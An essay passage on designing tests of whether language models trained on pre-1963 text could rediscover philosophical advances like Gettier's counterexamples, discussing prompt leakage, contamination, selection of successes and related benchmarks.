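A better model may be possible, since Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to match GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT. But a model at that level might still be too weak for philosophy. GPT-3.5 Turbo did only slightly better than random ratings when Cooper and colleagues tested it on judging philosophical arguments. A corpus extending to 1962 would be larger, but Levine and colleagues stopped at 1930 because of US copyright, so researchers would need permission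 to use much of the later philosophy.

The existing models are a poor choice for the Gettier case. Luo and colleagues mention a family with cut-offs between 1900 and 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters and are designed to fill in missing words, so they are unsuitable for writing essays.

Researchers who try to help a weak model with a more specific prompt might reveal the insight they are testing for. Asking for "a case where someone has good grounds for a true belief but is right by accident" would give away most of it. People who already know the insight can do this without noticing. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* describes a similar problem for historians of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget the war that followed.

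Even the neutral prompt specifies which account to examine, and part of Gettier's achievement was to see that it needed examining. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tests the ability to find research questions in astronomy. A program with no language model searched for tensions between published claims, and at every cut-off date it found questions that astronomers later worked on. Language models given only a prompt did not do so reliably. The experiment covered one family of models and one way of prompting, so it doesn't show that language models can't find such questions. However, a test that only scores a model's answers doesn't measure this ability.

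### Choosing only successes

What the test measures also depends on which advances people choose. Most philosophers agree that Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but they don't agree on what should replace it. If all the chosen advances are refutations, the test will mostly measure skill at refuting things. It might give a low score to a model that builds good theories, because there are few agreed theories for it to rediscover.

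An idea that many philosophers accept at one time can also be wrong. In the 1930s, many accepted the verification principle, which says roughly that a statement about the world is meaningless unless experience could count for or against it. Few accept it now. A test designed in 1940 might have given a model full marks for proposing it. Researchers could test whether a model produces abandoned ideas as readily as ones that lasted.

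A model might also find an excellent argument that no human has made. Judges looking only for Gettier cases would mark it as a failure, so they should ask colleagues to examine any other answer they find convincing. However, part of the test would then depend again on what experts like.

One alternative is to have AI systems look for hidden laws in artificial worlds, as *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests for physics. The designers of such a world know its laws and can keep them out of the training data. This method would suit logical uncertainty, but to use it for the definition of knowledge, the designers would already have to know the correct definition.

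### Testing today's models

Today's strongest models have read about Gettier, so researchers can't test them on his paper in the same way, but they could try to disguise it. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise landmark scientific discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a language model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two candidate explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The test used three episodes from the history of science and two invented ones, with 12 trials each. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, but only 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers replaced every name.

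The researchers conclude that the model seemed to be recalling the episodes rather than judging them. But its score also fell, from 83% to 25%, on the invented episodes, which it could not have been recalling. Removing the names may also have removed meaning that the model needed. Disguising a Gettier case would have the same drawback. If you replace "knows" with a made-up word, nobody has an intuition about whether that word applies to the man with the stopped clock.

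Testing models on new arguments would be cheaper and fairer. Researchers could ask 60 philosophers for objections to published papers that they have written down but haven't shared online or with an AI. A model would read each paper and give its five best objections. Judges would check whether these included the philosopher's objection, and would rate all six without knowing who wrote which. Journals could supply many more objections from old referee reports, with the referees' permission.

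This needs no special training, has little risk of leaks and tests models at their full strength, but nobody knows yet which of the 60 objections are any good. Gettier's argument has survived sixty years of criticism, whereas a new objection might fail as soon as its author presents it to colleagues. A match would show that the model can anticipate what a philosopher will say, which is useful but isn't the same as making an advance.

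Researchers have already run similar tests in science. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and Gao, 2026) collects 17,000 examples in which a model reads the papers that a later paper built on and predicts the later paper's main insight. This makes it practical to test thousands of cases, but choosing those papers for the model may remove much of the difficulty, since an advance often consists of seeing which ideas belong together. In *InquiTree* (2026), a test of research skills based on 30 papers, every model except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after its training cut-off than on earlier ones. The later papers might also have been harder, but the pattern is a good reason not to trust a high score on problems a model may have read about.

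### One capacity or several

Success with Gettier alone wouldn't show whether philosophical competence is one capacity. Researchers would also need to test the 1962 model on advances in other fields, such as Newcomb's problem in decision theory and the non-identity problem in ethics, and see how practice changes its performance. They could give one copy of the model extra training on finding faults in definitions of knowledge, using only examples from before 1963, and another copy the same amount of training in mathematics.

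Suppose the model at first succeeds in 1% of its attempts at each target. If practice on definitions raises this to 5% for Gettier and 4% for each of the other two, while practice in mathematics changes little, that would be evidence for one general philosophical capacity. If only the Gettier figure rises, that would be evidence for separate skills in different areas of philosophy. If practice in mathematics helps with all three as much as practice on definitions does, philosophy probably needs only general intelligence. Researchers should score proposing arguments and evaluating them separately, because the benefits of practice might carry over to other fields for one but not the other.

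With 3,000 attempts at each target, a rise from 1% to 5% would be far too large to be due to chance. But the attempts cover only three problems, and Newcomb's problem might be harder to rediscover than Gettier's. Researchers would need several targets in each field to separate the difficulty of a problem from the difficulty of its field, and there may not be enough advances that philosophers agree on.
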